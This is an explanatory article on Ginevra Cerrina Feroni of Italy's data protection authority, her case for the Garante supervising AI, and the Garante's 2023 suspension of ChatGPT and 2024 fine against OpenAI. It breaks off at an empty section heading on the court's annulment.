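# Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and the Italian data protection authority's actions against ChatGPT

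## Who Cerrina Feroni is and how the Garante works

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni is an Italian professor of constitutional law and the vice-president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the independent authority that enforces data protection law in Italy. In March 2023 the Garante became the first data protection authority to block ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, with a provisional order (the suspension order). In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million in decision 755. Cerrina Feroni was the rapporteur for that decision, the board member who presents a case to the others before they decide. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. Cerrina Feroni has also argued in her own name that data protection law already governs AI and that the Garante should supervise it.

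### Career and election

She was an academic before she joined the Garante. The CV of Cerrina Feroni (2020), dated June 2018, lists a full professorship in Italian and comparative constitutional law at the University of Florence since November 2005 and membership of the bar since 1996. She sat on the governing committee of the Italian Association of Constitutionalists, co-directed its journal, and had served two terms as vice-president of the Italian association for comparative public law. She also held advisory posts under governments with different majorities. She advised the culture ministry on constitutional questions from 2008 and joined the Letta government's expert commission on constitutional reform in 2013. According to WomenTech's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, the environment minister named her to the national commission on environmental impact in August 2019, and since June 2023 she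 has sat on a committee at the prime minister's office that works out which public services the state must guarantee throughout the country. WomenTech also lists columns for *Il Dubbio*, *Il Giornale* and *Corriere Fiorentino*.

Cerrina Feroni's 2018 CV lists research topics ranging from administrative courts and the integration of migrants to health systems, opera houses and waste management, but not data protection. This is a little awkward because Article 153 of Italy's Privacy Code, in the text that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali publishes, calls for candidates with proven experience in data protection, particularly on the legal or computing side. However, the CV predates her election by two years, and comparative constitutional lawyers regularly work on fundamental rights. In 2025, Centro Diritti Umani's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* described her as active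 on privacy, fundamental rights and new technologies.

Parliament elected the present board on 14 July 2020. The Chamber of Deputies chose Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza, a technology lawyer, and the Senate chose Pasquale Stanzione, a jurist, and Agostino Ghiglia, a former member of parliament, according to *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members* from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals. At their first meeting, on 29 July, the four unanimously made Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice-president, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

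The vote came more than a year late. The previous board's term ended on 19 June 2019, and Parliament then repeatedly postponed the election (Panetta 2020, *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*). Such delays are common in Italy. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, found at least 13 late renewals across nine independent authorities since 2014, with an average delay of more than eight months.

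It is harder to establish which parties backed her. In November 2025, when opposition parties wanted the whole board replaced, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni replied that Parliament had elected it under the previous coalition of the Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, and that its members were those parties' picks (QdNapoli, *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy, opposizioni chiedono l'azzeramento*, 2025). She is right about which coalition governed at the time, but it is doubtful that those parties picked all four members. The two chambers elect the board by limited vote, in which each member of parliament may vote for fewer names than there are seats, and this normally lets the opposition win a seat too. In 2012, two members came from the Democratic Party's list and two from that of Silvio Berlusconi's party, as Blitz Quotidiano reported at the time. The Chamber votes on persons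 by secret ballot, so no roll call shows which deputies chose Cerrina Feroni.

Her term lasts seven years and cannot be renewed. Counting from 29 July 2020, it ends in July 2027, unless Parliament is again late in choosing successors. While she serves, she may not practise as a lawyer, work as a consultant or hold elected office, and the university must place her on unpaid leave.

Scorza resigned from the board in January 2026, the same month police searched the Garante's offices in a criminal investigation that reportedly covers all four members, according to Prima Pagina News (2026). His seat was still empty on 2 July 2026, when Stanzione used his annual report to urge Parliament to fill it, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. The board had all four members when it dealt with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

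### How the Garante reaches a decision

The Privacy Code divides the authority into a board with four seats and, below it, the Office, a staff of at most 200 permanent employees under a secretary general. The Office investigates cases for the board to decide, and Article 166 of the Code requires this separation when a case may end in a penalty.

The Garante can open a case after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its staff may then demand information and documents from a company, or inspect the places where it handles data. If they think they have found a violation, they send the company a notice of the alleged breaches. The company has thirty days to send a written defence and can ask for a hearing. The rapporteur then presents the file to the board, and the members vote. If they split evenly, the president's vote prevails. The published decision names the rapporteur, who signs it together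 with the president. For example, Licia Califano, as rapporteur, and Antonello Soro, then president, signed the Garante's *Delibera Garante privacy 4 aprile 2019 n. 99* (2019), which sets the time limits for the authority's proceedings.

Along with a fine, the board can order a company to run a public information campaign about data protection, as it did with OpenAI. Half of each year's income from fines goes back to the fund that pays for the Garante, where it is reserved for awareness work, inspections and applying the GDPR. A company can settle the dispute by complying and paying half the fine within the time limit for going to court. Otherwise it can challenge the decision before an ordinary court, which may suspend the decision during the case. Neither side can bring an ordinary appeal against the court's judgment. They can only go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary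 court, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the facts.

All this takes months or years, but in an emergency the president can issue an order alone. Two days after the suspension order against ChatGPT, Scudiero (2023) explained in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that Stanzione had signed it under this power and that it would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a month. The Code also lets the Office skip the advance notice to the company where a warning would defeat the purpose of the measure. The vice-president takes over the president's functions when he is absent or unable to act, so the emergency power could in principle fall to Cerrina Feroni, though it did not in March 2023.

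A decision of the Garante is therefore not a personal statement by Cerrina Feroni. Stanzione issued the suspension order himself before the board adopted it. Decision 755 is a collective act. As rapporteur, she presented the case to her colleagues, which ties her to the decision more closely than an ordinary member's vote would, but does not establish who drafted which passage or whether she would have written the same reasons alone. Evidence of her own views has to come from what she published or said under her own name. Likewise, Scorza and Stanzione both spoke often in public about AI, but their remarks bind neither her nor the board.

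### The rules the Garante applies

The Garante relies mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in every member state since May 2018. EU legislators wrote it before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and several of its concepts take some effort to apply to them.

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. With a chatbot, this includes a health worry that a user types in and the name of a village doctor on a web page that the company copied to train its model. The doctor has the same protection as the user, though he may never have heard of the product. His case is harder in almost everything that follows because the company has no contact with him.

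Nearly anything a company does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it, counts as processing, and all processing needs a legal basis. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract, and legitimate interest. A company that trains a chatbot on the doctor's web page therefore needs a legal basis for the training, even though anyone can read the page. It may well need a different one for storing its users' chats, since each purpose must be justified separately.

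Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person who gives it can withdraw it. For example, a user consents when she switches on a setting that clearly offers to let the company train its model on her chats. Consent need not be in writing, according to a guide to the GDPR by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, but the company must be able to prove that she gave it, and for sensitive data such as health information it must be explicit. However, a company that copies a large part of the web cannot ask everyone whose name appears there for consent.

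This is why AI companies tend to rely on legitimate interest, which requires a three-step test instead of consent. The company must have a lawful and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A chatbot maker would argue that building a useful model requires a great deal of web text. It would then have to show why names and private details must stay in that text and why the doctor's interest in being left out weighs less. The doctor also has a right to object. Competent lawyers can honestly disagree about this balance, which depends heavily on facts such as what the company filtered out, whether people could have expected this use of their data, and how easily they can opt out.

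A company that collects data directly from a person must explain at that moment how it will use the data and on what legal basis. A chatbot's sign-up page, for example, should tell users whether their chats will train the next model. A company that gets the data from somewhere else must still inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In that case, it must make the information public. A notice on the company's website, or a campaign in newspapers and on television, is about the only way to reach the doctor.

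Accuracy is one of the GDPR's basic principles, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong personal data. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a doctor has a fraud conviction, the answer contains inaccurate data about him. Someone could find and fix that error in a hospital database, but a language model has no such entry to fix. It composes the answer from patterns learned in training and may word it differently the next time. The company can block answers about the doctor or retrain the model, but neither is a correction in the ordinary sense. The law doesn't settle what a "reasonable step" requires here, and companies and regulators have an interest in filling that gap differently.

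Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means a company must build in safeguards from the start rather than add them after complaints. For a chatbot, this could mean removing phone numbers and home addresses from text before training on it. The same article covers default settings, so it also matters whether the company trains on users' chats by default.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A bank that let a chatbot reject loan applications with no human review would come under this rule. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can demand that a human review the case. The article is narrower than its reputation suggests. It doesn't cover most conversations with a chatbot, such as a request for a birthday poem,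 and it matters more for systems that rank workers or score borrowers.

To enforce these rules, Article 58 lets every national authority limit processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it completely. The Garante can order a company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, though it cannot outlaw the chatbot itself. Since a chatbot cannot answer Italian users without processing their data, the company may have little choice but to switch the service off there. Scudiero read the suspension order as a measure that in effect made ChatGPT inaccessible from Italy. Under Article 83, the maximum fine for breaches of the basic principles, including the lack of a legal basis, is €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Article 25, it is half that.

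Which authority may use these powers depends on where the company is based. Under the one-stop shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. If a chatbot maker runs its European business from Dublin, a complaint from a user in Naples goes to the Irish authority, which drafts the decision. The Garante can comment on the draft. Disputes between authorities go to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit. In urgent cases, a national authority can take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

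A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can proceed against it separately. OpenAI was in that position in spring 2023, when it had only an appointed representative in the EU. Scudiero pointed out that the other national authorities could follow Italy's example without coordinating, but hoped they would not, because a cross-border problem needed a common answer. Ireland's authority became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its suspension order before that date and decision 755 almost nine months after it.

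## Should the Garante supervise AI? Her case and the case against

The AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, leaves each member state to choose the authorities that enforce most of it. While the Act was still a draft, Cerrina Feroni argued that Italy should choose the Garante. She argued this most boldly in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, her preface to a book by Lazzini on digital ethics, she called the authority the "natural" recipient of the draft's supervisory powers. She returned to the subject in January 2023, in a speech at the book's launch in the Chamber of Deputies. *Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali* (Cerrina Feroni, 2023), a reworked version of that speech, appeared on the news site Key4biz six weeks before the suspension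 order against ChatGPT.

### From personal data to the Garante

She starts from the claim that AI depends on data, especially personal data. This is too strong as a claim about all AI, since a model that forecasts storms needs almost no personal data. Her narrower argument in the Key4biz article is more convincing. The draft AI Act put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and she pointed out that most of these belong to areas where nearly all the data is personal, such as biometric identification, education, health care, welfare and immigration. She thought the Act might apply on its own only in infrastructure, and that companies in the other areas would also have to follow the GDPR.

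She then argues that Article 22 of the GDPR already limits what a machine may decide about a person, and gives a mortgage, an insurance policy and a medical diagnosis as examples. She credits the Garante with applying the principle before the GDPR existed, though an EU directive had contained a similar rule since 1995. She also thought Article 22 would fill a gap in the draft AI Act, which dealt mainly with developers and gave the people affected no way to intervene. Article 86 of the final Act narrowed that gap by letting people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it doesn't give them a right to human review.

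As a constitutional lawyer, she cares most about Article 25 of the GDPR, the duty to build in data protection from the start. Engineers who follow it must design for a value as well as a function. She concludes that the article has an almost constitutional character because it is a founding condition for how algorithms operate in society and carries constitutional rights into the digital world. She is describing its importance, not its legal rank. EU legislators can amend Article 25 like the rest of the GDPR, whereas the right to data protection is set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

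Article 25, the provision she values most, is also limited in practice because it binds whoever decides how and why to use personal data, not the maker of the software as such. In the recital she quotes in support, the legislators only encourage makers to take data protection into account. If a hospital buys a badly designed diagnostic program, the hospital is responsible for it under Article 25. The AI Act applies directly to the developer, which is a reason for having a second law.

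She spends most of the preface listing cases as evidence that no other authority, existing or new, knows as much about keeping AI within legal limits. In 2013 the Garante set conditions for the *redditometro*, a tool the tax agency used to find people whose income looked higher than they had declared. In 2016 it let a bank recognise customers by how they behaved on its website, provided the bank collected only the data needed for security. In 2020 it objected to the health ministry's plan to profile every patient by chronic illness and income in order to divide the national health fund among the regions. No law allowed this, and the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, agreed with the Garante. She also cites the fines against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the delivery company Deliveroo, and a decision against a university that used software to watch students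 during remote exams.

The list shows that the Garante has long experience with profiling, in government as well as business. However, she uses the term AI loosely, applying it even to Immuni, the Covid-19 contact-tracing app, which mainly recorded which phones had been near each other. In the main text of the Key4biz article, she also carelessly writes that the Garante banned advertising screens that estimated the age and sex of passers-by, but according to her own footnote it allowed them under conditions. More importantly, none of these cases required the authority to test whether a machine or a medical device was safe, which is a large part of the work under the AI Act.

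Three of her other views are inconsistent with distrust of AI. She considers technology neutral and says that whether it is good or bad depends on how it is used. She criticises the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics for paying more attention to risks than to opportunities. In 2023, she warned that the GDPR and the AI Act together could produce too much regulation. For example, the draft AI Act required developers to carry out risk assessments much like those already required by Article 35 of the GDPR.

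The warning about overlap could support her conclusion, since a university whose exam software is covered by two laws would probably rather answer to one authority than to two. But in the Key4biz article she no longer calls the Garante the natural supervisor. She asks whether data protection authorities should do the job or whether someone has a better proposal. She thinks dividing the job among several authorities would be reasonable but would probably lead to different rules in different sectors. She ends by claiming only a "central role" for data protection authorities, a phrase the preface had used alongside the bolder claim.

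### Her later writing and speeches

Since then she has written more about what machines should not decide than about who should supervise them. In *Intelligenza artificiale e sistemi di scoring sociale* (2023), she looked at systems that score people on their behaviour and argued that the remedy lies in human ethics. She returned to the topic in English with *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, published in the journal of Spain's data protection authority. That paper, whose references run to September 2025, begins with China's social credit system but covers two European cases in more detail.

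The Dutch tax administration wrongly demanded that about 35,000 parents repay childcare benefits. It had used a learning algorithm to choose whom to check for fraud. When the Dutch data protection authority tested the algorithm with pairs of invented people who differed only in nationality, the algorithm assigned a higher risk to the one who was not Dutch. Cerrina Feroni concludes that automation makes a flawed procedure worse, and that a human has to be able to check the results. She adds that this is hard to ensure when governments introduce such systems to save on staff.

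The Italian case supports her legal argument better. The Mevaluate platform calculated people's reputation scores from their criminal, tax, work and education records. The Garante declared this unlawful in 2016. A Rome court annulled most of that decision in 2018, reasoning that people had agreed to the scoring. In 2021 the Court of Cassation sided with the Garante and held that consent is invalid if people cannot know how the algorithm works and what it takes into account. The court applied the Italian rules that preceded the GDPR, but Cerrina Feroni argues that the GDPR confirms its reasoning. The case is good evidence that data protection law can govern an algorithm, but it doesn't show which authority should enforce a different law.

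She ends the article by demanding that AI systems doubt themselves and call in a human whenever they are unsure that they are protecting human values. The idea is attractive but would be hard to carry out. Engineers can measure how certain a model is of a prediction, but a model can be very certain and still discriminate, as the Dutch one perhaps was. The article is also slightly at odds with her earlier view that technology is neutral, because she now describes AI systems as a new species of machine, different from every earlier tool, and wants people to give them an ethics.

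Her speeches treat AI as a constitutional matter. In the title of a 2024 keynote, she asked whether AI needs a constitution. The Senate's human rights committee scheduled a hearing with her on AI for 9 May 2024 (Senato della Repubblica, *Ordine del giorno*, 2024). In November 2024 she was on the programme of a conference in Florence with a talk on Article 16 of the EU treaty as a legal basis of the AI Act. The topic bears on who should supervise AI, because Article 16 requires independent authorities to supervise data protection. If the whole Act rested on it, the Garante would have a strong claim to supervise AI. However, the legislators relied on it only for a few rules, mainly on how police use biometric systems, and based the rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

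She made her most direct statement about supervision with Stanzione, at the close of a meeting of the G7 countries' privacy authorities in October 2024. The two insisted that these authorities must have an independent role in governing AI "regardless of political choices", according to ANSA's *AI must focus on persons, Constitution says privacy G7* (2024). By then, the Italian government had already proposed that others supervise AI. Her view of the law has barely changed since 2022, but she now claims less for the Garante, at least in what she has published alone.

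### The case against

AI can do serious harm without using anyone's personal data. A faulty program that controls a power grid could black out a city, and expertise in privacy law would be of little help. In *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the legal scholar Cappai described the AI Act as partly a product safety law and partly a fundamental rights law. Enforcing the product safety part requires people who can test whether a system is accurate and can withstand an attack. The Garante could hire them, but it would have to grow. In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that member states choose their data protection authorities to supervise AI, but even it said that these authorities would need more staff and money.

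A rights authority may also give too little weight to innovation. Cappai observes that the law often allows several readings, and that an authority can choose a stricter or looser one in good faith. He places the Garante's practice on generative AI, including its action against ChatGPT, on the strict side. Fondazione Luigi Einaudi (2025) makes a broader argument, not about the Garante, that treating AI mainly as a threat leads to hasty rules and leaves some parts of the world behind in development. A company that gives up on a useful product because of an uncertain legal risk doesn't file a complaint, so an authority that mostly hears from people whose rights are at stake may not notice the loss.

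The Act's two aims can conflict even within the field of rights. To find out whether recruitment software disadvantages disabled applicants, a developer may need data about disability, which the GDPR gives special protection. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under six conditions. An authority used to asking companies to collect less data might read these conditions too narrowly, though one with little experience of sensitive data could easily read them too broadly.

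Another worry, which Cappai doesn't raise, is concentration of power. The Garante would have decided both whether a company may use personal data and whether its system may stay on the market, and it could have imposed fines under either law. Four people would have held this power. Half of the income from data protection fines already returns to the authority's fund. Courts can correct mistakes, but the judgment on OpenAI's fine came 16 months after the Garante's decision. The worry is smaller for the largest models, because the European Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises general-purpose models under the Act.

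The EDPB argued for giving the role to data protection authorities because they already have much of the expertise and would give companies and citizens a single point of contact. The Garante told Parliament and the government in March 2024 that it was independent, unlike agencies tied to the executive, and that choosing it would reduce conflicts over who is responsible for what. Cappai finds these arguments pragmatic but not decisive. He argues that a country can choose another authority without breaching the AI Act, and that doing so does not in itself weaken data protection, because the GDPR still applies and the Garante keeps all its powers under it.

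The Garante can act against an AI system that misuses personal data whoever enforces the AI Act, which makes Cerrina Feroni's conclusion less urgent. Critics who fear a strict Garante would also gain less than they might hope from a friendlier AI supervisor, because the Garante could still tell a company to stop processing data. On balance, her argument supports giving the Garante a strong role wherever AI systems judge people, but not making it the supervisor of all AI.

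### What Italy chose

The government's bill, which reached Parliament in May 2024, instead named the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the national AI authorities. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 17 September 2025 (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025), and it became Law 132 of 23 September 2025.

AgID promotes AI and oversees the bodies that check whether AI systems meet the legal requirements. ACN supervises the systems themselves, with powers to inspect and fine, and promotes AI in relation to cybersecurity. Both agencies therefore have to promote AI as well as police it, which may create a conflict of interest. The Bank of Italy, the market regulator Consob and the insurance regulator Ivass supervise AI in their own sectors.

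The board had tried to win a larger role. The Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (2024), its opinion of 2 August, approved the bill subject to a long list of conditions. All four members took part, including Cerrina Feroni, and Stanzione was the rapporteur. The board took note of the government's choice of AgID and ACN but repeated its objections of March. It asked for a seat on the committee that coordinates the authorities, a say in the national AI strategy, and copies of AgID and ACN files that raise data protection questions. It also hoped to become the authority that approves police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places.

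In one request, the board overstated what the AI Act requires. It wrote that Article 74(8) obliged Italy to designate the Garante for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, border control and justice. In the text that Cappai quotes, member states may instead name another authority that meets the same conditions as a data protection authority in the police sector. Italy could therefore lawfully have chosen another authority, although the Garante was the obvious candidate.

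Cappai examined the version that the Senate passed in March 2025. It placed the coordinating committee in the prime minister's office and included the heads of the two agencies and of a government department, but not the Garante. He thought adding a seat for the Garante would not be enough. AgID and ACN might be independent enough for the AI Act, he wrote, but they are not independent authorities, and the government should not oversee their dealings with bodies that are. He wanted them to meet in a neutral forum. But he disagreed with the board about the national strategy, because he considered setting it a political task that an independent authority should stay out of.

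The Garante kept its existing powers under the law and gained a few tasks. For instance, researchers who use health data to develop AI under the law's special rules must notify the Garante, and may start after thirty days if it doesn't block them. Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026) lists companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in schools among the subjects the Garante worked on in 2025.

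### How independent is the board?

Independence is the Garante's clearest advantage over AgID and ACN, whose directors the government appoints. Its members are elected by Parliament and can't hold outside jobs, but these rules don't guarantee independence, and since autumn 2025 critics have questioned whether the members act independently.

The first dispute was with *Report*, an investigative programme of the public broadcaster RAI. The Garante fined RAI €150,000 because *Report* had broadcast a private phone call between Gennaro Sangiuliano, a former culture minister, and his wife. *Report* then showed footage of Agostino Ghiglia, a board member, entering the headquarters of Prime Minister Meloni's party the day before the board decided on the fine. Ghiglia denied any connection. After this, the opposition called for the whole board to be replaced. The footage raises a fair question about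 Ghiglia but is not evidence about Cerrina Feroni.

The criminal investigation does concern Cerrina Feroni. The financial police searched the Garante's offices on 15 January 2026, and LaPresse named all four members as suspects that day. *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, Cimmarusti's article in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reports that prosecutors suspect the members of embezzlement because they allegedly claimed expenses unrelated to their work and misused an official car. The prosecutors had not yet worked out the total.

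The members are also under investigation for corruption in connection with ITA Airways. Prosecutors allege that the board gave the airline only a formal sanction for irregularities in how it handled data, and that the members received executive-class loyalty cards worth €6,000 each. The airline's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 belonged to a law firm that Guido Scorza had founded and where his wife was still a partner.

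Cimmarusti gives details about Scorza's link to that firm and about Stanzione, whose rent for a flat in Rome is part of the inquiry. He reports no such details about Cerrina Feroni. The accusations against her are those prosecutors make against all four members, including that they acted in agreement. The only reply in the article is from Stanzione, who told reporters he was calm. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and a shared accusation doesn't show what each member did. The Court of Auditors, which examines the use of public money, has its own inquiry.

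The ITA Airways accusation, if true, would damage the case for the Garante more than the expenses would. An authority that accepts benefits from a company it supervises is not independent of that company, however well the law protects it from ministers. Even then, AgID or ACN would not necessarily have been the better choice, since both have ties to the government. The scandal also cannot explain Italy's decision, because the government proposed the two agencies more than a year before the scandal began.

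By July 2026, only Scorza had left the board. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, Stanzione mentioned no other vacancy when he urged Parliament on 2 July to fill that seat, which means he, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia were still in office almost six months after the searches. This is the latest dated information about the board's membership.

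## The ChatGPT case, from the 2023 suspension to the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the full text of decision 755, the leak lasted up to nine hours and may have affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March and told the affected users the next day, but never notified the Garante, which opened an inquiry after press reports.

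### The suspension order

The leak was small, and the board later treated it as a minor matter. The leak mainly drew the Garante's attention to how OpenAI used personal data in general. Stanzione, the Garante's president, didn't mention it in his order of 30 March (Garante Privacy, 2023).

He gave four grounds. OpenAI did not tell its users, or the other people whose data it had collected, how it was using that data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms restricted the service to people aged 13 or over, but it did not check users' ages, so younger children could get answers unsuitable for them.

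The weakest part of the order is its claim of urgency. All four problems dated from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, if not earlier. Stanzione justified using his emergency power by saying there was no time to convene the board, but he didn't explain why its four members could not meet within a few days. The risk to children was the best reason to hurry, though it was not new either.

Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to calling the order a block, since it only limited data processing. She was right about the law, but OpenAI did cut off access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. Although the order came from the data protection authority rather than the government, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according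 to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

### Nine conditions and the return of the service

OpenAI's managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. The board instead confirmed the order on 8 April and set nine conditions three days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). All four members, including Cerrina Feroni, took part in the 11 April decision, with Stanzione as rapporteur.

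OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April to get the order suspended:

- publish an explanation of how it used personal data to train its models, addressed to non-users as well as users
- let non-users object to this use of their data
- correct false information about people on request, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up
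- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead
- let users object too, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask users their age and keep out minors.

The other two had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start the checks by 30 September. It also had to run an information campaign by 15 May on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and agree the content with the Garante in advance.

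On 28 April, OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions. It had rewritten its privacy policy, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, and added forms that let people object or ask for deletion. ChatGPT was available again in Italy the same day, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported.

OpenAI had met some of the conditions loosely. It said it was still researching how to correct false information, and meanwhile offered people an email address and a form. The board had asked for an age gate that excluded all minors, but OpenAI let in anyone aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed. A ten-year-old could still get in by entering a false date of birth. The Garante nevertheless acknowledged OpenAI's progress and let the service return while the inquiry continued.

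In September 2023 OpenAI chose the company Yoti to run stronger age checks for users in Italy. Users could show an identity document, use a credit card, or send a selfie from which software estimated their age, with an average error of 1.79 years. That is accurate enough to tell an eight-year-old from an adult, but much less useful for telling a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

### Was the block justified?

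The simplest defence of the Garante is that it applied the law. A contributor to the University of Verona's Univr Magazine called the four grounds specific and well argued, and found it more puzzling that other EU countries had not followed Italy. A memorandum to the Camera dei deputati (2024) adds that the Garante could act against ChatGPT, as it had against the chatbot Replika, because data protection law governs the use of personal data for training.

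Megale argues that the Garante's measures against ChatGPT were ineffective because the GDPR is outdated. He expected little better from the draft AI Act, which he found too rigid. The events of April 2023 only partly support him, since within a month OpenAI gave people information and ways to object that they had not had before. But he has a point on accuracy, because the board had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI could not correct what its model generated.

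The block also cut off ChatGPT's users in Italy, who numbered 1.8 million a month in March 2023, for about four weeks. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, an academic article about the order, discusses how to balance data protection against freedom of expression and freedom of enterprise. Stanzione's order contains no such balancing. He may have thought that an emergency measure didn't need it, but a shorter deadline for changes instead of an immediate stop would have spared users the interruption.

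The criticism that Italy acted alone is weaker. OpenAI had no lead authority at the time, so the Garante didn't have to wait for another regulator. On 13 April, two weeks after the order, the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT, which gave the national authorities a way to coordinate. An earlier task force would have been better, but the Italian order may well have hastened its creation.

Cerrina Feroni is not known to have defended the block in any interview or column, and her Key4biz article came out before it. The block fits her general view that the GDPR already applies to AI, but she could hold that view and still think Stanzione acted too hastily. Her documented role in spring 2023 was taking part in the board's decision of 11 April.

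### Decision 755

Cerrina Feroni had a larger role in the decision on the fine, for which she was rapporteur. The Office sent OpenAI its notice of the alleged breaches on 26 January 2024, and OpenAI defended itself in writing and at a hearing. On 2 November 2024 the board found five violations. On most points it judged the situation as it stood on 30 March 2023, so OpenAI's later improvements could reduce the fine but not undo the violations.

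Much depended on when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had released a research preview and had not expected a mass product, and argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started to use it as a service. The board replied that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service, not whether the public finds it. Because OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world, including the EU, the board applied the GDPR from the day of the launch. This seems right, since otherwise a company could ignore the rules until its product became popular.

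The board's most important finding was that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started. OpenAI said it relied on legitimate interest, but the first draft of its written assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The board left it to Ireland to decide whether training on personal data was lawful and whether legitimate interest could justify it.

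On transparency, the board found that the privacy policy was available only in English and was hard to find during sign-up. It gave users only a vague explanation that OpenAI would use their data to improve its services, and it contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up warning that its trainers might review conversations, and to more than 170 posts, papers and other publications since 2016. The board answered that ordinary people had no reason to read them, so someone whose web page ended up in the training data would have had to follow AI research to learn about it.

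OpenAI had a better answer on age checks, arguing that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires them, that ChatGPT was not aimed at children, and that it filtered harmful content for everyone. The board relied on Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR, which impose general duties to take suitable protective measures. It also noted that OpenAI's own terms required parental permission for users aged 13 to 17, but OpenAI had no way of knowing whether a user was a minor, let alone whether a parent had agreed. The board dropped a related charge about children's consent because OpenAI provided the service on the basis of a contract.

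The fourth violation was the failure to report the leak to the Garante. OpenAI said it had told the Irish authority within the 72-hour limit and had assumed in good faith that this authority would pass the information on. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, a day after it reported the leak. The board held that a company with no establishment in the EU must notify the authority of every country where the leak affected people.

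OpenAI had also disobeyed the order to run an information campaign. On 15 May 2023, *La Repubblica* published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the company bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. It also put up a web page and proposed a video with the Garante. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand. OpenAI later offered to use television and radio, but the Garante thought these plans would also reach too few people. In its defence, OpenAI said it had no marketing department, had had little more than a month, and had perhaps misunderstood the order. These excuses explain why the campaign was poor, but not why OpenAI failed to consult the Garante first.

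### How the board arrived at €15 million

The board started from OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, about €948 million. The legal maximum for the more serious violations was 4 per cent of that, or about €38 million. The board treated the violations on legal basis, transparency and age checks as one course of conduct and fined OpenAI €9 million for all three. It added €320,000 for not reporting the leak and €5.68 million for the failed campaign. The total was about 1.58 per cent of turnover.

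The board considered OpenAI grossly negligent because the company had launched a worldwide service without even minimal compliance. It also stressed the number of people affected, potentially everyone in Italy with public information about them online. It treated OpenAI's new privacy policy, age gates and steps to limit personal data in training as mitigating factors.

More than a third of the fine was for the campaign, which looks high next to the €9 million for the violations that had led to the suspension. The board reasoned that the campaign had been one of the conditions for reopening ChatGPT, and that non-users had no other way to learn about their rights.

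The Garante therefore also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT works, how it collects data for training, and how people can object or have their data deleted. The Garante had to approve the content in advance.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

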